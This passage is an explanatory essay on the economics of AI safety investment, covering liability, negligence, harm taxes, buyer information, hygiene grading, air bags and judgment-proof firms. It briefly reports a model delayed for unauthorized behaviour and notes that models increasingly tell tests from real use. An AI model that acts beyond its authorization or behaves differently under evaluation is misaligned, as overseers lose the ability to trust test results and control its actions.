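# When firms invest in safety under competition, external harm and uncertainty about safe designs

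## What a safety investment is and who decides on it

The maker of a dangerous product can usually make it safer by spending more on it. Economists who study product safety ask how much makers will spend, and how that compares with the amount that would be best for everyone the product can hurt. They and legal scholars developed the theory around older problems such as car accidents, pollution and adverse drug reactions. Since the late 2010s researchers have also applied it to firms that develop artificial intelligence (AI), whose products can fail in small ways, such as giving a customer wrong advice, and perhaps in very large ones.

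Three groups make the decisions. Developers, the firms that build and train AI models, decide how much to spend on safety and when to release. Buyers, including individuals, companies and public bodies, choose among the products. Legislators write the rules, including those under which a court can make a firm pay for harm. In early 2026 developers still had most of the discretion. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that had published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts were voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of the practices by law.

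### Forms of safety investment

A safety investment is money, computing power or time that a firm spends to lower the chance or the size of harm from its product. Testing is the most familiar kind. Developers run standard evaluations on a new model and have people attack it to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models, includes separate evaluations for biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, and sections on safeguards and on how an attacker might misuse the models.

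Firms also pay to change how a model behaves. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. If a customer asks about cancellation terms and the chatbot gives legal advice it should not give, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can train the model further on its own data or pay the model's maker to do more safety training. Both options require collecting examples and paying for the training run, and more examples mean fewer errors.

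A firm that delays a product for safety gives up sales while it waits, and a rival may get ahead. These losses may never appear in a safety budget. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports the explanation given by the company's head of safety systems, who said that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior, and that it "didn't quite meet the bar". A week earlier OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models until it had additional safeguards.

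Safety research takes computing power, or compute, that the firm could use for something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that splits its compute among capability research (work that produces stronger models), safety research and service to customers. The scenario assumes starting shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent. Extra compute for safety research must come from one of the other two uses. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but keeps new models on schedule. Taking it from capability research delays every later model, though less than proportionally: halving the capability research share slows that research to about 71 percent of its former speed. Gan also cites two figures far above the scenario's 5 percent. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to keeping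 superintelligent AI under control, and Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Some safety investments consist of forgoing revenue. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, mention a speed limit on self-driving cars, which makes the product perform worse, and a refusal to build certain facial recognition systems, which gives up all revenue from them. They expect that firms may never recover part of these costs through higher sales or avoided lawsuits.

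### Harm to users and external harm

External harm is harm to people who neither make nor buy the product. A single defect can cause both external harm and harm to users. Askell and colleagues illustrate the distinction with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles because of a brake part that could lengthen stopping distances or cause a loss of control. A brake failure can injure the people in the car, one of whom probably paid for it, as well as pedestrians and other drivers, who had no part in the sale.

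With AI, the victim and the buyer are often different people. When a court system buys software to predict which defendants will reoffend, the software's biases harm the defendants. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. The person in the image suffers, but the user gets what they wanted and may well prefer the less safe product. Customers who fear for their own safety can buy from another firm. Outsiders have no comparable protection unless the law makes the firm take their losses into account, or the people who run it do so out of conscience.

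Very large accidents cause both internal and external harm. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A disaster on that scale would also harm the firm's own staff, owners and customers. But they are a tiny fraction of the people at risk, so a firm that counts only their losses leaves out almost all of the harm.

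### A benchmark for how much a firm spends

The standard way to think about how much to invest in safety comes from the economics of accident law. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) models a party choosing how much to spend on care. More care lowers the probability of an accident, but each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The best amount for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, and a party that has to pay for all the harm will choose that amount out of self-interest.

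For a firm, write s for safety spending, p(s) for the chance of an accident given that spending, and H for the harm the firm counts, meaning the harm that enters its own decision for whatever reason. The firm minimises

s + p(s)H.

A convenient form for the risk is p(s) = p₀·exp(−ks). Here p₀ is the chance of an accident with no safety spending at all, and k measures how well the spending works. One more dollar of spending saves k·p(s)·H dollars of expected harm. The firm should go on until that saving has fallen to exactly one dollar, and solving for s gives

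s = ln(k·p₀·H)/k.

If k·p₀·H is below 1, the very first dollar saves less than a dollar, and the firm spends nothing.

Suppose the product has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident (p₀ = 0.1), an accident does $1,000 million of harm in total, and k is 0.1 per $1 million, so every $6.9 million of spending halves the risk. The outcome depends heavily on how much of the harm the firm counts.

| Share of the harm the firm counts | H | Safety spending | Risk that remains | Spending plus expected harm to everyone |
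|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 million | $23.0 million | 1% | $33.0 million |
| 20% | $200 million | $6.9 million | 5% | $56.9 million |
| 5% | $50 million | nothing | 10% | $100 million |

The firm in the middle row saves itself about $16 million compared with the firm in the first row, and adds $40 million to the expected harm. In this example, a firm stops spending on safety altogether once it counts less than a tenth of the total harm, so a firm that counts 5 percent of the harm does no safety work, rather than 5 percent of it.

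As long as the firm spends anything, the remaining risk is 1/(kH), which doesn't depend on the starting risk p₀. A firm with a more dangerous design spends more and ends at the same risk as a firm that began with a safer one. If the harm the firm counts, H, is halved, the remaining risk doubles.

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb set up nearly the same problem in 2002 for spending on computer security. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, an article on their model, gives their best-known result, which is that for two broad classes of risk function, a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of the loss it would expect without protection. Other functions can push the share higher, so this is only a rule of thumb. In the table, the firm that counts a fifth of the harm expects to lose $20 million if it does nothing, and it spends 35 percent of that. This is close to the ceiling based on its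 own losses, but it still leaves five times the risk that would be best for society.

The exponential curve is an assumption, and a different curve gives different numbers. Tsoy assumes that the cost of accidents falls as a power of the amount of safety data, consistent with what machine-learning researchers observe when they train models on more data. A simple curve of that kind is p₀/(1 + ks). With the same values as before, the firm that counts everything spends $21.6 million and leaves a risk of 3.2 percent, the firm that counts a fifth spends $4.1 million and leaves 7.1 percent, and the firm that counts 5 percent again spends nothing. The pattern is the same, but the remaining risk is much higher because later dollars reduce risk less than they do under the exponential curve. Tsoy applies the power law only to everyday errors, such as toxic output or bad advice, and excludes catastrophes.

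### Equilibrium and social optimum

The social optimum is the best choice when everyone's gains and harms count. In the example, it is to spend $23 million and accept a 1 percent risk. The optimum leaves some risk because spending another $1 million would prevent less than $1 million of expected harm.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. It need not be a good outcome. In an example from Shavell, drivers must fully compensate every injury, however carelessly the pedestrian behaved. Pedestrians then have no financial reason to take care, and drivers take as much care as makes sense given that pedestrians take none. Neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Yet the total cost of care and accidents would be lower if both sides were careful, so the equilibrium is not the social optimum.

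Economists have tried to estimate the social optimum for AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value people place on their own survival, which implies that a person would pay about $100,000, more than a year's output per head, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. If the risk would materialise over two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be worthwhile, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified, even with no weight on future generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a higher figure. A planner who cared about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid a chance of disaster of around 1 percent, while actual spending on AI safety research is close to zero percent of GDP.

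The two results measure different things, and the first is the better guide to a budget. The 10 percent is what it would be worth paying to remove the danger entirely. In the benchmark example, removing the whole risk would be worth $100 million to society, yet the best amount to spend is $23 million, because nobody can buy complete safety and each further million achieves less. Jones makes the answer depend on what the money achieves. Even so, 1 percent of GDP is far above "close to zero", and only quite pessimistic assumptions about the usefulness of safety work would close that gap.

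### What moves a firm's choice

Buyers and courts mainly affect H. If customers leave after an accident, or pay less for a product they distrust, the firm counts their harm because it loses revenue. Liability, the part of the harm that the law makes the firm pay for, can also add outsiders' losses to H.

A firm may also count external harm because its charter requires it or its people want to. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned public share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board. These arrangements don't specify how much weight outsiders get, so they raise H by an unknown amount. Askell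 and colleagues treat firms as if they cared only about profit, but call this a worst case that they do not find plausible.

Rivals can affect the other term, the cost of spending. Suppose each $1 million of safety work also costs the firm $1 million in sales to a faster competitor. The firm that counts all the harm then spends $16 million instead of $23 million and leaves a 2 percent risk, the same as if it had counted half the harm. Legislators can change H by changing liability, or they can bypass the firm's calculation with a minimum standard, a level of safety the law requires before a firm can sell.

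All of this assumes that the firm knows p(s), and in particular that it knows its spending works. How much a firm should spend depends heavily on k, the effectiveness of safety work. If safety work were a tenth as effective as in the example, even a firm that counted every dollar of harm would spend nothing. If it were about a third as effective, the same firm would spend $37 million, more than in the example, and the risk would still be above 3 percent. The size of a safety budget is therefore weak evidence of how careful a firm is.

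Nobody has a good estimate of k for AI. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well current risk management works in practice, partly because few incidents are reported. They also note that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good test results harder to trust. They add that developers cannot yet offer the numerical assurances that are normal in mature safety-critical industries. A developer may not even know whether a safe design exists, meaning a way of building the product that keeps its risk below an accepted level.

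## When buyers will pay for safety

A firm that knows how to make its product safer still has to decide whether it will recover the cost through sales. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that firms would often improve safety even without liability law, because a dangerous product can lose them customers. How much they improve it depends on what buyers stand to lose and what buyers know about the risk.

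### From full price to safety budget

Oi (1973), in *The Economics of Product Safety*, defines the full price of a risky product as its purchase price plus the average amount the buyer pays for the damage it does. Oi assumes that a buyer picks the grade of product with the lowest full price.

Suppose two AI bookkeeping programs do the same work. Program A costs $100 a year and has a 1 percent chance of causing the buyer a $5,000 loss, so its full price, including the expected loss, is $150. Program B costs the maker $20 more per customer and has a 0.2 percent chance of causing the same loss. At $120, its full price is $130, so buyers prefer it. They would pay up to $140 for B, which is $40 more than A, so a profit-seeking firm will make the $20 improvement. If several firms can make it, competition pushes the price of B down towards $120. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make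 Us Safer* explains that the price then rises by just the cost of the added safety, and buyers gain if they value the safety more than that.

The buyer here bears the whole loss, knows both risks and is free to choose B. Small changes to those assumptions remove the firm's reason to invest.

| Situation | Most a buyer would pay extra for B | Does a $20 improvement pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer bears the whole $5,000 and knows both risks | $40 | Yes |
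| The buyer bears $1,000 and outsiders bear $4,000 | $8 | No |
| The buyer thinks both risks are 30 percent of their true size | $12 | No |
| The buyer cannot tell B from A | $0 | No |

Legal compensation also removes the buyer's reason to pay for safety. Daughety and Reinganum (2016) note in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* that a buyer who expects full compensation ignores the expected harm when choosing. But the seller who has to pay the compensation then has its own reason to reduce the risk.

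Much safety work in AI is a single expense, such as a round of extra training, rather than a cost per copy. A firm with a million customers like those in the top row could spend up to $40 million a year on the improvement without losing money. With customers like those in the second row, it could spend only up to $8 million, although the improvement would prevent the same harm.

### One price for many buyers

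Buyers differ in how much they value safety, and a firm usually can't charge each one a different price. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, worked out what this does to a monopolist that chooses quality as well as price. Suppose the firm sells x units and considers a slightly safer product. It can raise its price only by the amount the marginal buyer would pay for the change, meaning the buyer who is closest to walking away. Its gain is x times that amount. The gain to all buyers together is x times the average amount they would pay. The firm therefore stops improving when

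x × (marginal buyer's valuation) = cost of a little more safety,

while the best point for buyers and firm together is where

x × (average buyer's valuation) = cost of a little more safety.

Suppose 1,000 customers would each pay exactly $100 for a product. A safer version would be worth $30 more to 800 of them and $5 more to the other 200, so the improvement is worth $25,000 to customers in total. Developing it would cost $10,000. If the firm charges $105, it takes in only $5,000 more. If it charges $130, it loses 200 customers and takes in $4,000 more. The firm does not develop the safer version because neither price would cover the development cost.

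The firm can avoid this by selling the safer version at $130 and the old one at $100. It then earns $24,000 more, which makes the development profitable. The 200 customers on the cheaper version keep the higher risk, even though giving them the safer version would cost nothing if the product is software. A developer that reserves its better safeguards for expensive plans would produce the same result.

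A monopolist can also err by supplying more safety than its customers as a group would want. This happens if the people hesitating over an AI product are the ones most afraid of it, because the marginal buyer then values safety more than the average buyer does. To correct either error, a regulator needs to know the average valuation, which Spence argues can't be inferred from market prices. *Product safety, contracts, and liability* also attributes the gap between private and social incentives to market power, even when buyers understand the risks and will pay to reduce them.

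*Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (Polinsky and Rogerson, 1982) adds buyers who underestimate their losses. They buy too much of a risky product because its full price looks lower than it is. A firm with market power sells too little because it keeps its price high, so the two errors partly cancel. Without market power, the best rule makes firms pay for all losses. With enough market power, a negligence rule does better, because a firm that takes proper care then pays nothing, and buyers who underestimate the remaining losses buy more. If market power is large enough, even no liability may be better than the negligence rule, although firms then leave the product too dangerous. This result depends on the victims and the buyers being the same people. When outsiders bear the harm, each additional sale adds to a loss that neither the buyer nor the seller has counted,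 so the case for encouraging sales is much weaker.

### Safety that buyers cannot see

Goldberg (1974), in *The Economics of Product Safety and Imperfect Information*, objected that safety is a problem only when buyers are badly informed, so Oi's model of well-informed buyers is a poor guide to policy. Oi's reply (1974), also titled *The Economics of Product Safety*, argued that policy should still aim to minimise the sum of accident costs and prevention costs. Both can be right, because a buyer would want to minimise Oi's full price but may lack the figures to do it.

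Buyers of many products never find out how safe the product is, even after years of use. If an AI system makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 conversations, a customer who has 1,000 conversations a year has about a 1 percent chance of encountering the error in that year. With a competing system that is twice as safe, the chance is about half a percent. Almost every customer of either firm will report no trouble, so customers can't tell from experience which system is safer. They have even less evidence about a fault that could cause a catastrophe but has not yet done so.

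Concern for its reputation can still keep a firm from cutting safety if customers might eventually find out. Suppose a developer can save $10 million a year by dropping a safety procedure, but would lose $200 million in future profits if customers learned of it. The firm keeps the procedure if the chance of discovery in a year is above 5 percent. At 2 percent, the expected loss is only $4 million, so the firm drops the procedure. Reputation also matters less to a firm that barely covers its costs, because it has little future profit to lose.

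Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, but that franchised units tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. How well reputation worked also depended on how many of a restaurant's customers came back. Even with these incentives, posting hygiene grades significantly improved hygiene.

Firms voluntarily disclose less about their quality than theory predicts. In theory, if inspection is cheap and credible, the safest firm publishes its result. Customers then assume that a silent firm is no better than the average of those left, so the next safest publishes too, and so on until only the worst stays silent. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues examined voluntary hygiene grades in Maricopa County, Arizona, and found that only 58 percent of inspections led to a grade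 posted online. Restaurants with bad results generally disclosed less, as expected, but among restaurants graded A, the better ones disclosed less than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that some excellent restaurants stay silent to show that they don't need the grade.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, by Jin and Leslie, is the best-known measurement of how disclosure affects firms. It studies restaurants in Los Angeles County, which had inspected kitchens for years without requiring restaurants to show customers the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within a month the county had voted to introduce grade cards. From January 1998, each restaurant received a card after its next inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for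 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and only the numerical score if it was below 70. Each city in the county decided whether its restaurants had to display the card.

Inspectors arrived at random times and cities adopted the rule on different dates, so Jin and Leslie could compare the revenue of restaurants that had cards with that of restaurants still waiting for one. They matched inspection records with sales-tax data for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before the cards, revenue did not change when a restaurant became cleaner or dirtier. With compulsory display, revenue rose 5.7 percent at A restaurants (nearly $15,000 a year for an average one), rose 0.7 percent at B restaurants and fell 1 percent at C restaurants. Inspection scores rose 5.3 percent where display was compulsory and 3.9 percent where it was voluntary, though some owners in the voluntary cities may have been preparing for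 a rule they expected.

A higher score can mean a cleaner kitchen or a more lenient inspector. To tell the two apart, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital records and estimated that the cards cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) cast doubt on that finding in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the cards arrived, and that illness was falling as the outbreak faded. They also applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, and found nearly the same apparent effect.

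Jin and Leslie (2019) replied under the same title that the decline was still pronounced compared with central and northern California. They conceded that it was insignificant compared with the rest of southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have influenced restaurants nearby. That is possible, but the outbreak alone also explains the pattern. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue and score results, so there is still good evidence that customers responded to the cards. The evidence that food became safer is much weaker, because the hospital records were supposed to rule out lenient grading as the reason scores rose. An AI developer whose sales depended on a safety grade could likewise raise it by making its product safer or by making the test easier, and the second might be cheaper.

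The way safety information is presented affects how strongly buyers respond. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores online reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to other restaurants. A prominent alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive a second.

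### Seat belts and air bags

The car industry's saying that safety doesn't sell goes back to Ford's 1956 models. In the usual account, which Arbel (2026) repeats in *Catalytic Regulation*, Ford offered seat belts for $9 but gained no competitive edge from its safety campaign. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that Robert McNamara, the executive behind the campaign, was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars.

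*Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005), a history of air-bag regulation, gives details that don't fit the saying. A Ford survey found that 60 percent of the public had heard and understood the safety message, and demand for seat belts far exceeded the company's plans. Chevrolet did outsell Ford by a wide margin early in the model year, and Ford quietly switched to other advertising themes, but some Ford executives thought sales would have been even lower without the safety campaign. Total sales don't show whether buyers wanted safety, because people choose between a Ford and a Chevrolet for many reasons. Seat belt orders are a more direct measure of that demand.

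Arbel's favourable example is Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the design. Arbel says Volvo saw that customers cared about safety, and that acting on this helped make it one of the world's most recognised car brands. But a famous brand is weak evidence of the belts' effect on sales, and Arbel gives no sales figures. Because Volvo shared the design, customers could also get the same protection from a competitor. Managers who simply wanted fewer deaths might have made the same decisions.

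Air bags provide better data. General Motors sold few of them in the mid-1970s, as did Mercedes-Benz in Europe in the early 1980s, but according to Albaum manufacturers did little to promote them and few buyers knew about them. A US rule then required automatic crash protection in all cars of the 1990 model year and allowed manufacturers to use either air bags or automatic seat belts. In March 1990 two Chryslers with air bags collided head-on in Virginia and both drivers walked away, which Chrysler advertised heavily. More than 500,000 new cars had driver air bags in the 1989 model year, and more than 2.3 million had them in the next. By the 1994 model year, 91 percent of passenger-car models had them.

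Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, explain this growth by comparing what consumers were willing to pay with what manufacturers offered. They estimate that the average buyer would pay $331 for a driver's air bag in a 1991 car and $512 in a 1994 car. They attribute the rise to buyers hearing about real crashes from the media and friends. They conclude that the market worked efficiently and that the value of safety regulation was in doubt.

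Albaum answers that the air-bag industry would probably have died in the early 1980s without government support, and that the rule prompted manufacturers to offer air bags at all. Albaum, who had been on the board of the insurance institute that supported the book and an officer of an insurer that favoured air bags, acknowledges not being neutral, but the objection is still a good one. Manufacturers could have complied with cheaper automatic belts, so their move to air bags is evidence that buyers wanted them. But buyers came to want them after seeing them work in crashes, and the rule had helped put them on the road. In Europe, where no rule required air bags, they spread in the 1990s after news of the American experience arrived.

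Surveys from the period show that stated demand can far exceed purchases. Albaum reports that in a national poll in late 1990, two-thirds of respondents had recently seen or heard an air-bag advertisement. Half of those wanted a car with an air bag, and 2 percent had one. Many of them presumably meant what they said, since cars with air bags sold well once they were common. A firm that looked only at purchases in 1990 would have underestimated the demand.

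Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner later used the rules as a natural experiment in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life* (2015). They studied used cars from the years in which particular models gained air bags, sometimes abruptly from one model year to the next, and inferred from the demand for air bags how much people would pay for a lower risk of death. Their estimates are imprecise, but the median is $9 million to $11 million per life saved, about the value Jones uses for AI risk. At $10 million per life, a buyer would pay $500 for a device that lowered the chance of dying by 1 in 20,000.

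Paying for a safety device does not always make the buyer safer. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire air bags and antilock brakes, but that the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggest that drivers used the added protection to make faster trips. Albaum cites figures from the US road safety agency showing that air bags alone reduced driver deaths by 14 percent, so air bags do protect drivers in a crash. But a driver who speeds up because of an air bag puts pedestrians at more risk. People who trust an AI system because of its safeguards may similarly give it riskier work.

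### Demand for safer AI

Some buyers of AI, such as Tsoy's travel agency, bear part of the harm themselves and so have a direct reason to pay for safety. But they may not be able to judge the risk before buying. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect, and add that even specialists find it hard to explain a neural network's decisions.

What a firm puts into safety is as hard for buyers to check as the results. Arbel writes that the OpenAI team that was promised 20 percent of computing power received 1 to 2 percent. A customer comparing two chatbots could not have noticed the difference.

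Concern about AI in opinion surveys is a poor predictor of revenue, because a person can sincerely want safer AI and still not know which product to pay more for. Sales figures are hard to interpret because a new model usually arrives with new abilities, a new price and new safeguards together, and any of them might explain its success. The air-bag studies worked because buyers could identify the device and researchers could put a price on it. Researchers could run an equivalent test for AI by offering customers the same model with and without an independent safety check, at randomly chosen prices, and recording what they bought.

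Certification could supply the missing label, as the grade cards did for kitchens. It needs a measurement that tracks safety, but Arbel notes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability. A buyer who pays extra for a high score may be getting a more capable model rather than a safer one. Even from a sound certificate, buyers would learn mainly about a product's risk, and it would not make them pay for harm to others. Arbel proposes to address this with a tax credit for customers of certified AI services, perhaps 10 percent of the price. In the bookkeeping example, a 10 percent credit cuts the price of program B from $120 to $108. That is $8 more than program A, which is the most extra that a buyer who bears a fifth of the loss would pay.

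### Paying for other people's safety

Buyers may all want less external harm and still choose the product that causes more of it. For example, a million customers might choose between a standard AI service and a safer one that costs $20 more. Each purchase of the safer service reduces the group's expected harm by $50 in total, spread evenly. If everyone buys it, each person pays an extra $20 and gains $50. But each buyer's own purchase returns only 0.005 cents to them, so the standard service is the better deal for each buyer whatever the others do. A firm that makes its service safer at this price therefore loses customers to one that doesn't. Better information doesn't help, because these buyers already understand the harm.

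The argument assumes that buyers care only about themselves. Buyers who also care about strangers will choose the safer service if they value a dollar to a stranger at 40 cents or more. Most customers are unlikely to care that much about strangers, but some probably do. If a fifth of customers pay for the safer service, a firm can stay in business by serving them, and the harm falls by a fifth. The risk falls by much less than a fifth for accidents that would affect everyone and that any one careless product could cause.

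Staff and investors are better placed to push for safety, because one engineer or one large shareholder can affect a firm more than one customer can. Askell and colleagues note that employees of technology companies have already shown that they care about the social effects of what they build. An engineer who accepts lower pay to work at a more careful developer is in effect paying for other people's safety. Refusing to work at a careless developer achieves less if someone equally good takes the job, just as refusing to invest in one achieves less if others supply the money.

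Microsoft could not count on its customers to pay for safeguards against the misuse of facial recognition, because those safeguards often protect other people. Askell and colleagues cite this as the reason the company called in 2018 for regulation that would require such safeguards. Regulation would also have made its competitors pay for them.

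## Harm to outsiders: liability and insurance

Courts can make a firm pay for harm to people who never dealt with it. Without this liability, the firm's prices don't reflect that harm. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) explains why, using taxis as an example. Competition pushes fares down to the cost of running the taxi, which doesn't include pedestrians' injuries if pedestrians bear those losses themselves. Fares are then too low, so passengers take too many rides and more accidents happen. If drivers must pay for pedestrians' losses, they have a reason to buy better brakes. Fares also rise to cover the accidents that still happen, so people take fewer rides.

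### Strict liability, negligence and harm taxes

Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than "due care", a standard that the court sets. In the benchmark example, the best amount of safety spending is $23 million, and both rules lead the firm to spend that amount. A strictly liable firm does so because it bears the whole expected harm. Under a negligence rule with due care set at $23 million, a firm owes nothing if it spends that much. If it spends less, it is liable for all the harm it causes, and its spending and expected payments together exceed $33 million.

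Negligence and strict liability treat the remaining risk differently. After spending $23 million, the firm still has a 1 percent chance of causing $1,000 million in harm, an expected $10 million. If the product earns the firm its full value of $30 million, a firm under a negligence rule will launch it and gain $7 million, while society as a whole has an expected loss of $3 million. A strictly liable firm would not launch, because it would have to pay for the remaining harm. Courts nevertheless reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives, as Shavell notes. The law professor Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It* that developing the most advanced AI systems belongs in the same category as blasting dynamite or keeping a tiger.

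A harm tax charges the firm for expected harm, whether or not an accident happens. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, points out that the danger of an oil tanker depends on its hull, its crew and the coast it sails past. A tax that accounts for all of these is impractical, so Shavell models a tax on the amount of oil carried. The owner of a sound tanker then pays as much per barrel as the owner of a leaky one, and neither saves any tax by training the crew. A tax on the computing power used to train AI models would likewise not reward careful developers. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips and spending the revenue on safety research, which could still reduce the risk.

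| Rule | What the firm pays | What a court or regulator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | All harm, after it happens | The size of the harm and who caused it |
| Negligence | All harm, if the firm took less than due care | The same, plus how careful the firm was and how careful it should have been |
| Harm tax | Expected harm, in advance | The chance and size of harm for each firm, and how its precautions change them |

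The second row is hard for a court to apply. The Berkman Klein Center's *Legal Theory* gives the example of a fire that does $10,000 of damage and that a $9,999 precaution would have prevented. A court that looks only at the fire will call the owner negligent, but the expected loss beforehand was only $100, so the precaution would have been a waste of money. With AI, a court would also have to decide how well a given safety measure works, which developers themselves don't know.

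Strict liability leaves that judgement to the firm, so the outcome depends on what the firm believes. If the firm in the benchmark example thinks the risk is half its true size, it spends $16 million under strict liability and leaves a 2 percent risk. It would still spend $23 million under a negligence rule, because even by its own estimate, falling short of due care would cost it more. In *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, Franzoni recommends strict liability with damages above the actual harm when the firm thinks the risk is lower than the victims do. Doubling the damages would raise this firm's spending back to $23 million.

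### Harm larger than the firm

A firm can't pay more in damages than it has, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard analysis of how this limit affects safety. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability, so they take too little care and may also take up an activity that is not worth its risks. One of Shavell's examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

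Even large AI developers could cause more harm than they can pay for. Consider a developer worth $400 billion whose model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million. The firm can lose at most $400 billion, so its own expected loss is only $40 million, 8 percent of the expected harm. A $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $250 million of expected harm but reduce the firm's expected loss by only $20 million.

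The firm also has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller. Limiting the harm to $1 trillion would prevent $400 million of expected harm but save the firm nothing, since it would go bankrupt either way. Weil's essay in Noema makes this point about any system that might do enough damage to bankrupt its maker. Liability adds even less incentive if the disaster would destroy the business anyway, for example because customers would leave or the government would shut it down.

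When a firm's assets can't cover the harm it might cause, a negligence rule gives it a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. In the benchmark example, a firm with $400 million in assets and strict liability for $1,000 million of harm spends $13.9 million on safety and leaves a 2.5 percent risk. Its spending and expected payments total $23.9 million. Under a negligence rule, it can avoid all liability by spending $23 million on full care, so it does. With less than about $370 million in assets, it would ignore the standard. The developer worth $400 billion would ignore any standard that cost more than $40 million to meet.

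*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, finds that the ranking reverses if care requires money rather than effort. A firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on care to its victims anyway, so care is cheaper for a firm that may go bankrupt. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, accepts this but notes that the effect shrinks as the accident becomes less likely. The effect should therefore be small for rare disasters.

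Firms can also limit how much they stand to lose from liability by placing risky work in a subsidiary with few assets. Courts can respond by holding the parent company liable, and legislators can require a minimum level of assets. Shavell objects that an asset requirement shuts out small firms whose activity would be worth its risks.

### Harm with no defendant or no court

Some victims never find out who harmed them. If criminals use an AI model to write malicious software, investigators may not learn which model it was. Other harms are too small for any one victim to sue over. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating firms that escape detection from firms that cannot pay, a distinction that earlier writers often did not make. If victims identify the firm in one case out of four, a court can restore its incentive to prevent harm by awarding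 four times the harm, but higher awards have no effect on a firm that is already bankrupt.

A harm tax does not depend on identifying who caused the harm. Shavell suggests this as a reason to tax air and water pollution, where the source is hard to prove and each tonne does roughly similar damage. When liability and a harm tax are both available, Shavell finds that firms should be fully liable and that the tax should cover only the expected harm they would not pay for through lawsuits. If victims sue successfully in 40 percent of cases, the tax should equal 60 percent of the expected harm.

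The tax also has an advantage against very large harms, because a developer worth $400 billion could easily pay a $500 million charge. But to set that charge, the regulator would have to know that the chance of harm was one in 10,000. If it believed the chance was one in 100,000, it would charge a tenth of the right amount, and it probably wouldn't learn of the mistake from an accident for a long time.

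Human extinction would leave no plaintiffs, defendants or courts, and a collapse of government might leave many victims with no one to enforce a judgment. Weil writes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. If that is right, ordinary liability fails to address most of the expected harm, even if courts handle every smaller case perfectly.

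### How much society should spend

Jones's estimate gives some idea of how much safety spending may be missing. In the model, people give up consumption for a period, ten years in the baseline, to lower a one-time risk that AI kills everyone at the end of it. If s is the share of income they spend, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

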